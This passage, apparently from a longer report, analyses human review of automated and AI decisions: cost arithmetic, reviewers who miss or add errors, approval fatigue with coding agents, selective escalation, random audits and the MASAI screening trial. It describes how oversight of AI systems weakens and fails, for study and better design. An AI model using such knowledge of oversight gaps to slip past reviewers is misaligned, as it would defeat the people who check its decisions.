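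A bank can easily cap how much its own agents submit, though it could hardly make customers wait in line before buying groceries. If an employee can check 20 refunds an hour, the bank doesn't have to let an agent submit 400. Limiting the flow is therefore simplest where the institution itself controls the volume, which is the situation Naito sets aside. The drawback is that the agent does less.

### Whether real review must be slow

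Checking a decision often takes far less work than making it, so faithful review of every decision need not make automation pointless. Some people draw that stronger conclusion from the argument because they assume a faithful reviewer has to repeat the work. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 gives that number. Suppose a loan officer needs 20 minutes to decide an application and three to check the software's decision, and has to redo one application in 20 from scratch. The average is 3 + 20/20, or four minutes, so automation saves 16 minutes out of 20 with every application reviewed. But the time spent on review limits the gain, so the same staff can handle only five times as many applications.

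Quick checks work only for errors that a reviewer can find by comparing the output with a record. If software assessing a loan application misreads a salary, an officer with the payslip can see the mistake in seconds. But nobody can look up whether the applicant will repay, so the officer can only form a second opinion, which may take as long as the first. Reid and colleagues draw a similar contrast between computer code, which programs can test, and legal work, which a qualified practitioner has to assess.

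Naito divides the reviewer's time into three tasks. *Triage* is identifying whether a statement is, for example, a fact, an inference or an opinion. *Judgment* is testing the statement by the standard for its kind. *Response* is acting on the result, such as by writing a reasoned rejection. Naito argues that more accurate AI shortens only judgment, largely because reviewers check less when errors are rare. The point about triage is convincing for free text from a general-purpose model, but less so for a bank, which can require its software to fill in fixed fields and show the source document beside each figure. These features could plausibly halve a three-minute review without weakening it, but reviewing all of a million decisions would still take 4,167 people.

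The more ambitious tool is a second AI system that checks the first. Naito objects that the checker can be wrong too, so a person who relies on an unverified one "certifies what has not been reviewed". A bank can partly meet this objection by testing the checker on cases whose answers it already knows. Good results give the bank grounds for trusting the checker in general, but the checker is still a substitute for full human review because no person has reviewed the individual decision.

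Review also turns into approval gradually as reviewers get less time. Patent examiners whose promotions left them fewer hours per application searched less and granted more patents, of lower average validity, according to research that Naito cites. They were still examining applications, but less well. A reviewer who spends 1.8 seconds on a decision is only approving it, but as the time falls from three minutes to that level, the reviewer probably loses the ability to find some errors well before others.

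### What the reviewers cost

According to the consultancy McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable cost of running an AI agent on a customer-service task in banking. Tokens, the units of text for which AI providers charge, frequently make up only 20 to 25%. These figures exclude fixed costs, such as computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey presents them as a general pattern, not as one bank's accounts. They are best read as informed estimates, because the article does not explain the calculation and McKinsey, which advises companies on AI projects, has an interest in the subject.

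It also describes partial review. For customer onboarding, a different task, McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of the agent's runs. If the customer-service figure is based on a similar rate, reviewing every run would multiply the variable cost by roughly four to eight. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, with five to seven agents and two to four teams overseeing them, the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. Four times the new cost is $40–$120, close to the old cost. This overstates the effect, since part of the new cost is fixed, but it suggests that having experts review every run could eliminate most of the bank's expected savings.

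McKinsey advises companies to redesign their work so that fewer cases need human review and each review is simpler. That can be good advice, but the reviewers' share of the cost does not measure how many errors they prevent. If tokens became cheaper, that share would rise even if the reviewers did the same work.

### What the argument leaves standing

The argument applies to high volumes of decisions, which many organisations don't have. An employer that uses software to sort 400 job applications couldn't credibly claim that nobody could read them all, because giving each one a three-minute review would take 20 working hours.

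Where volumes are high, many decisions are too small to justify a review. At £30 an hour, a three-minute review costs £1.50. In the card data described earlier, 0.19% of payments were fraudulent. At that rate, a perfect review prevents an average loss of about 2p on a randomly chosen £12 payment and about £38 on a £20,000 transfer. Money is an incomplete measure, since a wrongly refused £12 payment might be somebody's fare home, but no plausible allowance for such harm would justify reviewing every small purchase.

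Naito replies that in fields where single errors do grave harm, the absolute number of serious failures is what counts, and that number can rise even as the software improves. If volume grows tenfold and the error rate halves, five times as many people suffer an error. This is a good reason to restrict what the software may decide, or to slow its expansion until the error rate falls further, but it does not support a review that lasts 1.8 seconds.

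The conclusion rules out reviewing every decision properly at high volume and a bearable cost. An organisation can still review some decisions properly, set limits on what the software does, and watch its results. Suppose that 1,000 of the bank's million daily decisions are wrong and that its 84 reviewers read a random 1%. They will come across about ten of the errors and, if they catch three quarters of those, correct seven or eight. This does very little to protect the customers affected that day, and the bank could improve on it by choosing the cases instead of drawing them at random. But if a reviewer traces one of those errors to a faulty rule, the bank can correct the rule and prevent every later error it would have caused.

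## What a human reviewer catches and misses

The 84 reviewers in the example were assumed to correct three quarters of the errors they see and never change a correct decision to a wrong one. Real reviewers often fall short on both counts, sometimes by so much that customers would be better off without them.

### When review adds errors

Suppose a person reviews every decision. Let e be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, d the detection rate, and f the false-override rate, which is the share of correct decisions that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. Then:

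remaining error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Suppose an automated system gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and a human reviewer corrects 30% of the wrong decisions but makes 1% of the right ones wrong. In 100,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects 300 of the 1,000 wrong ones and spoils 990 of the 99,000 right ones. The errors the reviewer misses are 0.7% of all decisions and the errors the reviewer introduces are 0.99%, so the final error rate is 1.69%. The organisation has paid for every decision to be reviewed and now has 1,690 errors instead of 1,000.

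A reviewer who wrongly overrides 1 in 100 correct decisions can add almost as many errors as the system made. If the system is 99% accurate, 100,000 decisions include 1,000 errors and 99,000 correct decisions, and the reviewer would spoil 990 of the correct ones. Even a reviewer who caught every original error would only reduce the total from 1,000 to 990. A more accurate system makes the problem worse, because it leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to spoil. The table applies the same reviewer (d = 30%, f = 1%) to 100,000 decisions by three systems.

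| System's error rate | Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review | Review breaks even if f is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 3,000 | 900 | 7,900 | 3.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 | 990 | 1,690 | 0.30% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 30 | 999 | 1,069 | 0.03% |

The last column, ed ÷ (1 − e), is the largest share of correct decisions the reviewer can wrongly overturn before review does net harm. For the best of the three systems, that is about one in 3,300.

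There is a simpler way to put the condition: review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the 1% row, 300 of 1,290 overrides are right, or 23%. An organisation can estimate this share by having someone re-examine a sample of overrides, without hunting for missed errors among the approved decisions. (This assumes that changing a wrong decision makes it right. Where there are many possible answers, such as the price of a loan, a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another.)

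An error count treats all errors as equally bad, but some may be worse than others. If a missed fraud costs someone £20,000 and a false override delays an honest transfer by a day, 300 corrections are worth 990 delays. In the 1% row, review does more good than harm if each correction prevents over 3.3 times the harm a false override causes. That is plausible for large transfers but much less so for hiring, where a wrong rejection hurts the applicant about equally whether software or a manager made it.

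The formula also treats d and f as fixed, although both probably change when errors become rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched for tools in pictures that resembled X-rayed luggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Searchers who rarely find anything also tend to raise fewer false alarms, so f may fall along with d. A reviewer of a very accurate system might therefore change almost nothing, which would do little harm but still cost money.

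Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose research is presented in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, argue that firms may find it harder and more expensive to motivate overseers as AI becomes more reliable. One possible reason is that careful reviewers become harder to distinguish from careless ones. If each review takes three minutes and the AI errs 1% of the time, a perfect reviewer finds an error every five hours on average. At a 0.1% error rate, that rises to fifty hours, and for most of that time a colleague who approves everything unread produces the same results.

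### Recruiters and bankers with an AI adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals handle advice from a fair AI and from a discriminatory one (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to do two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to send back. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality among other facts, while the "fair" ones left those two out.

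In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. The AI graded every applicant and showed how much each characteristic contributed to the grade. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

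The professionals mostly ignored the AI's advice. Even when its overall grades for the two applicants differed clearly, they picked the one with the higher grade only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from chance. Their overrides lost them money overall, and most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Those with AI earned no more than those without it.

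The professionals still let the AI's bias through. Those who decided alone favoured women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such preference, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Despite the warning, professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair AI than the generic one. A reviewer can therefore disagree with a system very often and still fail to correct its faults.

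Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms, the opposite of automation bias. Adding up numbers is a poor substitute for a job, and the professionals saw six characteristics of each applicant instead of meeting anyone. The researchers also had too little data to hold back a separate test set, so the models may be less accurate than they appeared. But interviews with 13 of the professionals afterwards suggest that real offices have similar problems. The interviewees put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, wanted more guidance on when to override, and complained that nobody told them whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. Lenders can do this only in part, because they learn whether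 the customers they accepted repaid, but not whether the ones they refused would have.

Other reviewers defer far too much to the AI. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a University of Washington experiment in which participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, in four rounds. After a first round without AI, participants saw simulated recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased by race, and their choices mirrored the bias. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so participants had little reason to reject the advice, which may explain the difference from the European result.

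Both failures also occur in public services. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews research showing that London police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, regularly overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial. This raised detention rates, and judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. In the formula's terms, the police had a low detection rate and the judges had a high false-override rate.

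### Why explanations can make review worse

One remedy is to have the AI give its reasons, so that the reviewer can see where they go wrong. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested this. In it, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries to a global health competition run by MIT Solve. Some worked alone, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. According to a UMass seminar abstract, the AI was GPT-4, which is now an old model.

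Across 3,002 screening decisions, evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to make the decision it recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Evaluators who saw the AI's rationales complied more than those who saw only its recommendations, but their decisions were no better. They responded to how persuasive a rationale was and whether it was consistent across criteria, so they apparently took coherence as a sign of correctness. Coherence is a poor sign because a language model can also write a coherent rationale for a wrong recommendation. Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that the rationales led evaluators to reject unconventional entries with high potential.

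iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* presents the experiment as showing that explanations may lead to worse decisions than recommendations alone. The overall result is milder, since quality was no better with explanations, and the evidence of harm concerns one kind of entry. Both groups with AI also did better than the people who worked alone.

Older studies support the same conclusion. Green cites experiments in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, sometimes even when the explanations had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. In another experiment, people who could see a model's internal workings were worse at detecting its errors.

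A better-supported method is to make reviewers commit to a preliminary decision before they see the AI's. This guards against anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. But Mitchell and colleagues note that people may like a system less when it reduces their reliance on it. The method also gives up the main time saving of review, because a loan officer who must first decide an application unaided spends about as long on it as they would without the software.

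Neither the European experiment nor the health competition varied how much time reviewers had. The patent examiners described earlier provide a closer test of time pressure. When they had fewer hours for each application, they granted more patents, and those patents were weaker.

### Whether the pair beats the machine

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses came in tasks that required a decision, while creating content looked more promising. Combining the two tended to improve the result when people were better than the AI, and to worsen it when the AI was better.

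Most of those experiments predate today's language models, but later work has not overturned the pattern. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (2025) is an interview with the economist Alex Moehring, who studied fact-checkers and radiologists given AI and found disappointing results. In the European hiring and lending experiment, too, following the AI would have paid better than the decisions professionals made with its help.

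The health competition fits less neatly because it compared people with AI to people without it. It shows that AI improved the evaluators' decisions, but it doesn't show whether the evaluators improved the AI's. A hospital deciding whether to buy diagnostic software needs this comparison, but a bank deciding whether to keep a reviewer for software it already uses needs to compare the software's decisions with and without the reviewer.

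### How people review at work

Software developers are perhaps the best group to study, since they understand the technology and have used agents heavily. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 of them in July and August 2025. They began overseeing the agent before it did any work, by listing files it must never delete, drafting plans with it and breaking large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work. Those who noticed a problem midway often found it easier to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again than to correct it.

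Most of their effort went into reviewing the result, and here they had four shortcuts:

- They read the agent's plan and assumed that it had carried the plan out.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- In unfamiliar territory, they trusted the agent.

These approaches differ a good deal in quality. Tests are a real check if a person has made sure they cover what the software should do, as one developer insisted. Trusting the agent in an unfamiliar area is not a check. Another developer, who had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." The developer had read all of the code, but nobody could say what share of its errors they would have caught.

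Some developers reviewed agents' code thoroughly. One read and approved every line of serious work, because colleagues would rely on them to know exactly how it behaved. But reading an agent's code is harder than reading one's own. A developer who wanted to change a font size took a long time to find where to do it, and each correction by the agent meant reviewing everything again in case it had changed something else.

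Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness. Twelve of the 17 people they interviewed worked at the researchers' own company, their tasks were mostly small, and the study relied on their own accounts of what they do. Skipping live monitoring would be riskier for longer tasks. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, treats steering before the work, monitoring during it and auditing after it as all necessary but each limited. For example, an audit can establish that an agent altered the data, but only after it has done so.

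Agents that ask for permission cause *approval fatigue*, the fading attention described earlier. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts. The person answering usually wants the task finished, and a refusal delays it. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend that the person who approves an action not be someone who benefits from it. This is easy for a bank to arrange but hard for a developer working alone.

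In a notorious case of rapid approval, ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed denials of more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software flagged claims for tests and treatments that Cigna would not pay for given the diagnosis, and the doctors signed the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the report and said the process helped it pay routine claims faster.

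### What an approval rate proves

The 93% approval rate is much weaker evidence of bad review than the 1.2-second figure. Like the acceptance rates discussed earlier, it means little unless we know how often the system is right. If 5% of an agent's requests deserved refusal, a user who approves 93% would be slightly too strict, but if 20% did, the same user would be missing most of the bad ones. People also refuse harmless requests because they have changed their minds about the task.

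Review time is more informative, because it limits what a reviewer can have read. Nobody can open and assess a medical record in 1.2 seconds. But an average doesn't show how the time was spent. A doctor who thinks for a minute about whether a rule is sound, then signs 50 identical denials, also averages 1.2 seconds per denial. That doctor has reviewed only the rule, which could be reasonable for a billing mistake but not when a patient's condition might justify an exception.

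According to Green, several official guidance documents warn organisations that an algorithm's decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with it too often. This warning is misguided because it puts pressure on staff to disagree even when the algorithm is right. If a system is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers feel obliged to override 5% of its decisions, at least four in five of those overrides must be mistakes.

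The direct way to measure detection is to plant known errors among the real cases, as airport security does with fictitious weapons. Mitchell and colleagues propose this for people who oversee AI agents, with a break, a change of task or retraining for those who miss too many. A useful estimate requires a fair number of planted errors. If a team catches 50 of 100, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because crude fakes will make reviewers look better than they are. The organisation has to remove them before they take effect. But planting errors also makes errors less rare, which may in itself keep reviewers alert.

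Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether reviewers speed up while their approval rate stays the same, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They admit that this is workplace surveillance, and that staff may adjust to whatever managers measure. A reviewer who knows that speed raises suspicion can wait before clicking.

None of this works well where nobody can say what the right decision was. As *Automation Bias in the AI Act* explains, it is hard to show that a machine has unduly influenced a reviewer without knowing what an unbiased outcome would have been, and in hiring people disagree about what fairness requires. So while a bank can test reviewers by planting a misread salary, an employer would struggle to create a test shortlist that every expert agreed was unfair.

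### Green's case against oversight rules

Green uses the evidence of poor human review to make an argument about policy. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official texts on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machine, 14 stress that people keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. All of them allow governments to use algorithms as long as a person has some control.

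His objection is that people mostly cannot do what the condition requires. The rule therefore leaves the algorithm's faults in place while removing the main argument against using it. It also makes the employee the "moral crumple zone" described earlier, which protects the agency leaders who chose the software and the vendors who built it. After Detroit police arrested a man on a plainly wrong facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators.

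Green's clearest example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, when sentencing, as long as they use their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that scores are pointless if they may only accompany sentences that judges would have passed anyway. If scores are meant to improve sentencing, he argues, they have to change some sentences, so the court needs to know whether they are good enough to do so.

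He would reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and obtain approval after public review. If officials trust the algorithm only because staff will override it often, they should improve it or stop using it.

That last step goes too far. In the 10% row of the table, a mediocre reviewer removes about a fifth of the errors. Such an algorithm could be too unreliable to run alone and still be worth using with review, particularly if the staff made more mistakes before they had it. Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict more accurately than public servants. He also accepts that better training and design might improve oversight, though he doubts they could fully solve the problem.

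The rest of his argument still holds, because it doesn't require that reviewers always fail, only that an agency relies on them without having measured how many errors they catch and how many correct decisions they spoil. Agencies that had to produce those two numbers would sometimes find that review helps and sometimes that it makes decisions worse.

### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

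Green's reviewers are bad at the job from the start. Mitchell and colleagues argue that even good reviewers deteriorate, and the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes the same case. Both apply Bainbridge's point about lost practice to people who oversee AI. Mitchell and colleagues add that this decline could reinforce itself, because developers often train or evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour smooth, oversimplified plans, which are even harder to scrutinise.

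The best-known medical evidence comes from a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, which compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some before the centres introduced AI assistance and some after. The experienced specialists who did them found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of about a fifth within months. But the study wasn't randomized, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may have contributed to the drop.

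Much of the other evidence is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. The result may reflect the effort of writing, but the experiment did not test whether anyone became worse at finding another writer's mistakes. They also rely on developers' reports of dull, distracted reviewing. These describe a loss of attention, which a break might restore, and not necessarily a loss of skill. The interview study of 17 developers supports them on attention, but the two papers are not entirely independent because Samir Passi is an author of both.

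One objection is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The first point is convincing, but the second also limits their argument, because findings about the tools of 2025 may not hold for later ones.

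Reviewers probably lose skill when AI takes over the task that trained them, but how much they lose in an office is unknown. A loan officer who now only confirms recommendations no longer gets the daily practice that card-fraud investigators still get. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI. One day a month would take about 5% of a reviewer's time, which is worthwhile if it preserves the ability to spot a bad decision. New employees are a harder problem because they may never have learned the skill.

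### Call screeners who caught the errors

The most encouraging field evidence comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which telephone reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Software called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives them a score estimating the chance that a child will be removed from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the screeners' decisions. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, and, as Green acknowledges, they overrode many of the errors.

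This is evidence against any claim that people are unable to oversee algorithms. The screeners were ordinary employees with real cases, and nobody had told them about the fault. It also shows that people can work with a score every day without following it blindly. Green cites a contrasting study in which an algorithm's errors made experts' judgements worse, so the result does not always hold. It is also weak evidence about long-term deskilling, because the county had introduced the tool only a few years earlier and its staff had experience of screening calls without it.

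Unlike many reviewers, the screeners could form a view of the case that did not depend on the score, because they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. When faulty inputs distorted the score, this other evidence stayed intact. A loan officer who sees only the fields that the software has already used would have to telephone the applicant or ask for documents to get independent evidence.

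## Choosing which decisions a person reviews

If 84 reviewers can read only 1% of a bank's million daily decisions, how much good they do depends heavily on which 1% they read. Under selective review, a rule chooses the cases. Suppose a customer asks to transfer £6,000. Software decides to release the money and estimates the chance that this decision is wrong. The rule then checks the case against a few criteria, based on factors such as the amount and the estimate. If the case meets none of them, the bank sends the money. If it meets any, the bank holds the transfer and passes the case to a reviewer, which is usually called *escalation*. The reviewer then releases or refuses the transfer. The bank later uses the reviewers' findings and customers' disputes to adjust the rule.

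A case can reach a person by five routes, and each has its own blind spot:

| Route | Cases it sends | Errors it finds | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | Those where a mistake would do most harm | Expensive single mistakes | Small mistakes repeated thousands of times |
| Uncertainty | Those where the software's confidence is low | Mistakes in borderline or garbled cases | Mistakes made with high confidence |
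| Novelty | Those unlike the software's training data | Mistakes about new products or unusual customers | New scams that look like ordinary payments |
| Random choice | A fixed share of all cases | Common mistakes of any kind, including unsuspected ones | Rare mistakes |
| Appeal | Those where the affected person objects | Mistakes that someone notices and contests | Mistakes in the person's favour, and those nobody contests |

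A model can be confident about a case unlike any in its training data. For example, a credit model trained on people with salaries may give a very confident score to a novelist who lives on royalties, because its training data didn't show how such applicants differ. Developers therefore need to measure novelty separately from uncertainty, such as by calculating how far a case is from the nearest training cases.

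In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an executive at the database company MongoDB advises banks to escalate decisions to a person based on customer impact, value at risk, reversibility and uncertainty. The first three factors describe what is at stake. The list is sensible, but a bank still has to decide how much uncertainty justifies a review for given stakes.

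### Letting the software abstain

In *selective prediction*, the software either decides a case or abstains, and it abstains when its confidence falls below a threshold. The engineer C. K. Chow analysed the trade-off in 1970. With a threshold of 95%, a lender's software would decide the applications on which it is at least 95% confident and pass the rest to a loan officer. A higher threshold gives the officer more work and usually leaves fewer errors among the cases that the software decides. (Researchers in this field use "coverage" for the share the software decides, so their 95% coverage means that people handle 5%.)

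The method depends on the AI being less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. It also helps if the confidence is *calibrated*, meaning that about 95 of every 100 decisions made with 95% confidence are right. A lender can test this on old cases whose outcomes it knows.

Selective prediction doesn't account for whether a person would do better than the software. *Learning to defer*, which David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed in 2018, does so by training the system on people's past decisions as well as on the correct answers. Suppose the software is 80% confident about each of two loan applications. One has a blurred payslip, and officers get such cases right 98% of the time because they can telephone the employer. The other comes from the owner of a restaurant that opened last month, and officers get those right only 65% of the time. Selective prediction with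 a 95% threshold sends both applications to an officer, while a system that has learned to defer sends only the one with the blurred payslip.

The drawback is that the system needs records of how people decided similar cases, along with the right answers. Those records reflect the staff and working conditions at the time. If experienced officers leave, or if those who stay now see only difficult cases, the system may keep deferring to staff who are less skilled than the records indicate.

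### When a review is worth its cost

The threshold can come from a comparison of costs. An organisation should escalate a case when the expected loss that review avoids exceeds the cost of the review:

p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M > c

Here p is the probability that the decision is wrong, d is the detection rate, and L is the loss if a wrong decision stands. The second term subtracts the damage that reviewers do by overriding correct decisions, where f is the false-override rate and M is the loss from a false override. Finally, c is the cost of the review.

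Whether the £1.50 review from earlier pays for itself depends on the size of the payment. If reviewers catch 70% of errors and wrongly stop 1% of honest payments, at a cost of £20 each time, and fraud would take the full amount, then reviewing a £2,000 transfer pays once the probability of error exceeds about 0.12%. For a £12 payment, that threshold is about 20%. A bank that used one confidence threshold for both would review far too many small payments or far too few large transfers.

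L should include the customer's loss as well as the bank's. A bank that counts only its own losses will escalate frauds it might have to refund but ignore honest payments it refused, because those refusals cost it little. If the rule escalates more cases than the staff can review, the bank can start with the cases that have the highest expected gain per minute of review.

### What reviewing 5% can achieve

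Suppose software makes 100,000 decisions and gets 1,000 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. A rule sends 5,000 cases to reviewers, including 600 of the errors. The reviewers catch 70% of those errors and wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions they see. They correct 420 errors and introduce 44, so 624 remain, a rate of about 0.62%. If they catch only 30%, they correct 180, and the rate is about 0.86%. That is still an improvement, but the earlier calculation for full review showed that the same reviewers would have increased the error rate by reviewing every decision.

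All these figures are invented, and the result depends on the assumption that 5% of the cases contain 60% of the errors. In the table, the number of reviews stays at 5,000, and only the number of errors among the reviewed cases changes.

| Errors among the 5,000 reviewed cases | Final error rate if reviewers catch 70% | Final error rate if reviewers catch 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 600 (60% of all errors) | 0.62% | 0.86% |
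| 200 (20%) | 0.91% | 0.99% |
| 50 (5%, as in a random choice) | 1.01% | 1.03% |

With cases chosen at random, even the better reviewers do slightly more harm than good. A poor selection rule can therefore waste good reviewers.

A vendor may claim that its risk score captures 60% of errors, but the bank cannot confirm this from the escalated cases alone. By checking those cases thoroughly, it can count the 600 errors there, but it also needs to know that the other 95,000 cases contain 400 more. The only way to estimate that number without reading all 95,000 is to read a random sample of them.

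### What a random sample can prove

A random audit corrects few errors by itself, so most random reviews would fail the cost test above. They are useful because the organisation learns from them about the decisions that nobody read.

Suppose auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors. If the true error rate were p, the probability of that result would be (1 − p)^3000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. (For any error-free sample, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) At a million decisions a day, that could mean up to about 1,000 errors a day. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every error they read. If they recognise only 70%, the limit rises to about 0.14%, or about 1,430 errors a day.

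Rare and severe errors are the hardest to find this way. Suppose ten of the million daily decisions wrongly freeze the account of someone about to buy a house. A daily sample of 3,000 has a 3% chance of including even one of them. Auditors would take about a month on average to find the first case, and by then more than 300 customers would have been harmed. For a 95% chance of finding one on a given day, they would have to read about 260,000 decisions, which at three minutes each would take over 2,000 reviewers. If the bank knows that frozen accounts can do such harm, it can have staff review every freeze, but sampling offers little protection against kinds of severe error that nobody has anticipated.

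Auditors who review randomly chosen cases may still not judge them independently. In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by researchers at Meta, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) point out that the people who audit a platform's removals share a rulebook, training and tools with the system they measure. If the rulebook is wrong, the auditors will approve the wrong decisions.

The paper also describes a natural experiment that gives reason for caution about quality reviews. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals randomly picked 5–10% of its draft opinions for an extra check. Researchers later compared the checked cases with the rest and found that the check had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court sent cases back. This may be because the board's reviewers applied a different standard from the court's.

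### The MASAI trial

The strongest trial of reduced human reading comes from breast-cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one supported by AI. For the AI group, commercial software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

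Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the procedure cut radiologists' reading by 44% and found 29% more cancers, with no increase in false positives. Giving a second reading to 12 in every 100 women, instead of all 100, would cut reading by about that much.

Finding more cancers doesn't settle whether the procedure is safe, since the extra ones might be harmless. The trial's main measure was therefore *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years. The final results come from Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*:

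| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The new procedure had 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 cases against 93, but chance could easily explain the difference, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to call the procedure "non-inferior" if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly did. AusDoc's headline is too strong, but the trial gives good evidence that cutting the reading by almost half did not make screening much worse. The higher sensitivity is statistically clearer, although it did not extend to in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue.

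A bank should be careful about citing MASAI as a reason to stop reviewing decisions. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, and the software only selected which ones got a second look. The software also marked suspicious areas, so it is unclear from the trial how much of the benefit came from choosing cases well and how much came from helping radiologists read the images.

Lending and payments differ from cancer screening in other ways too. Fraudsters disguise their activity to get a low score. Cancers that screening misses are usually discovered later, but lenders don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Radiologists can also examine the image itself, so they have evidence that doesn't depend on the software's score, like the call screeners in Allegheny County.

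The trial's method can be applied to payments, at least. A bank could randomly assign transfers to its old review rule or to a lighter one, then compare fraud losses and complaints some months later. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes MASAI as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results, so such experiments are rare even in medicine.

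### What appeals reveal

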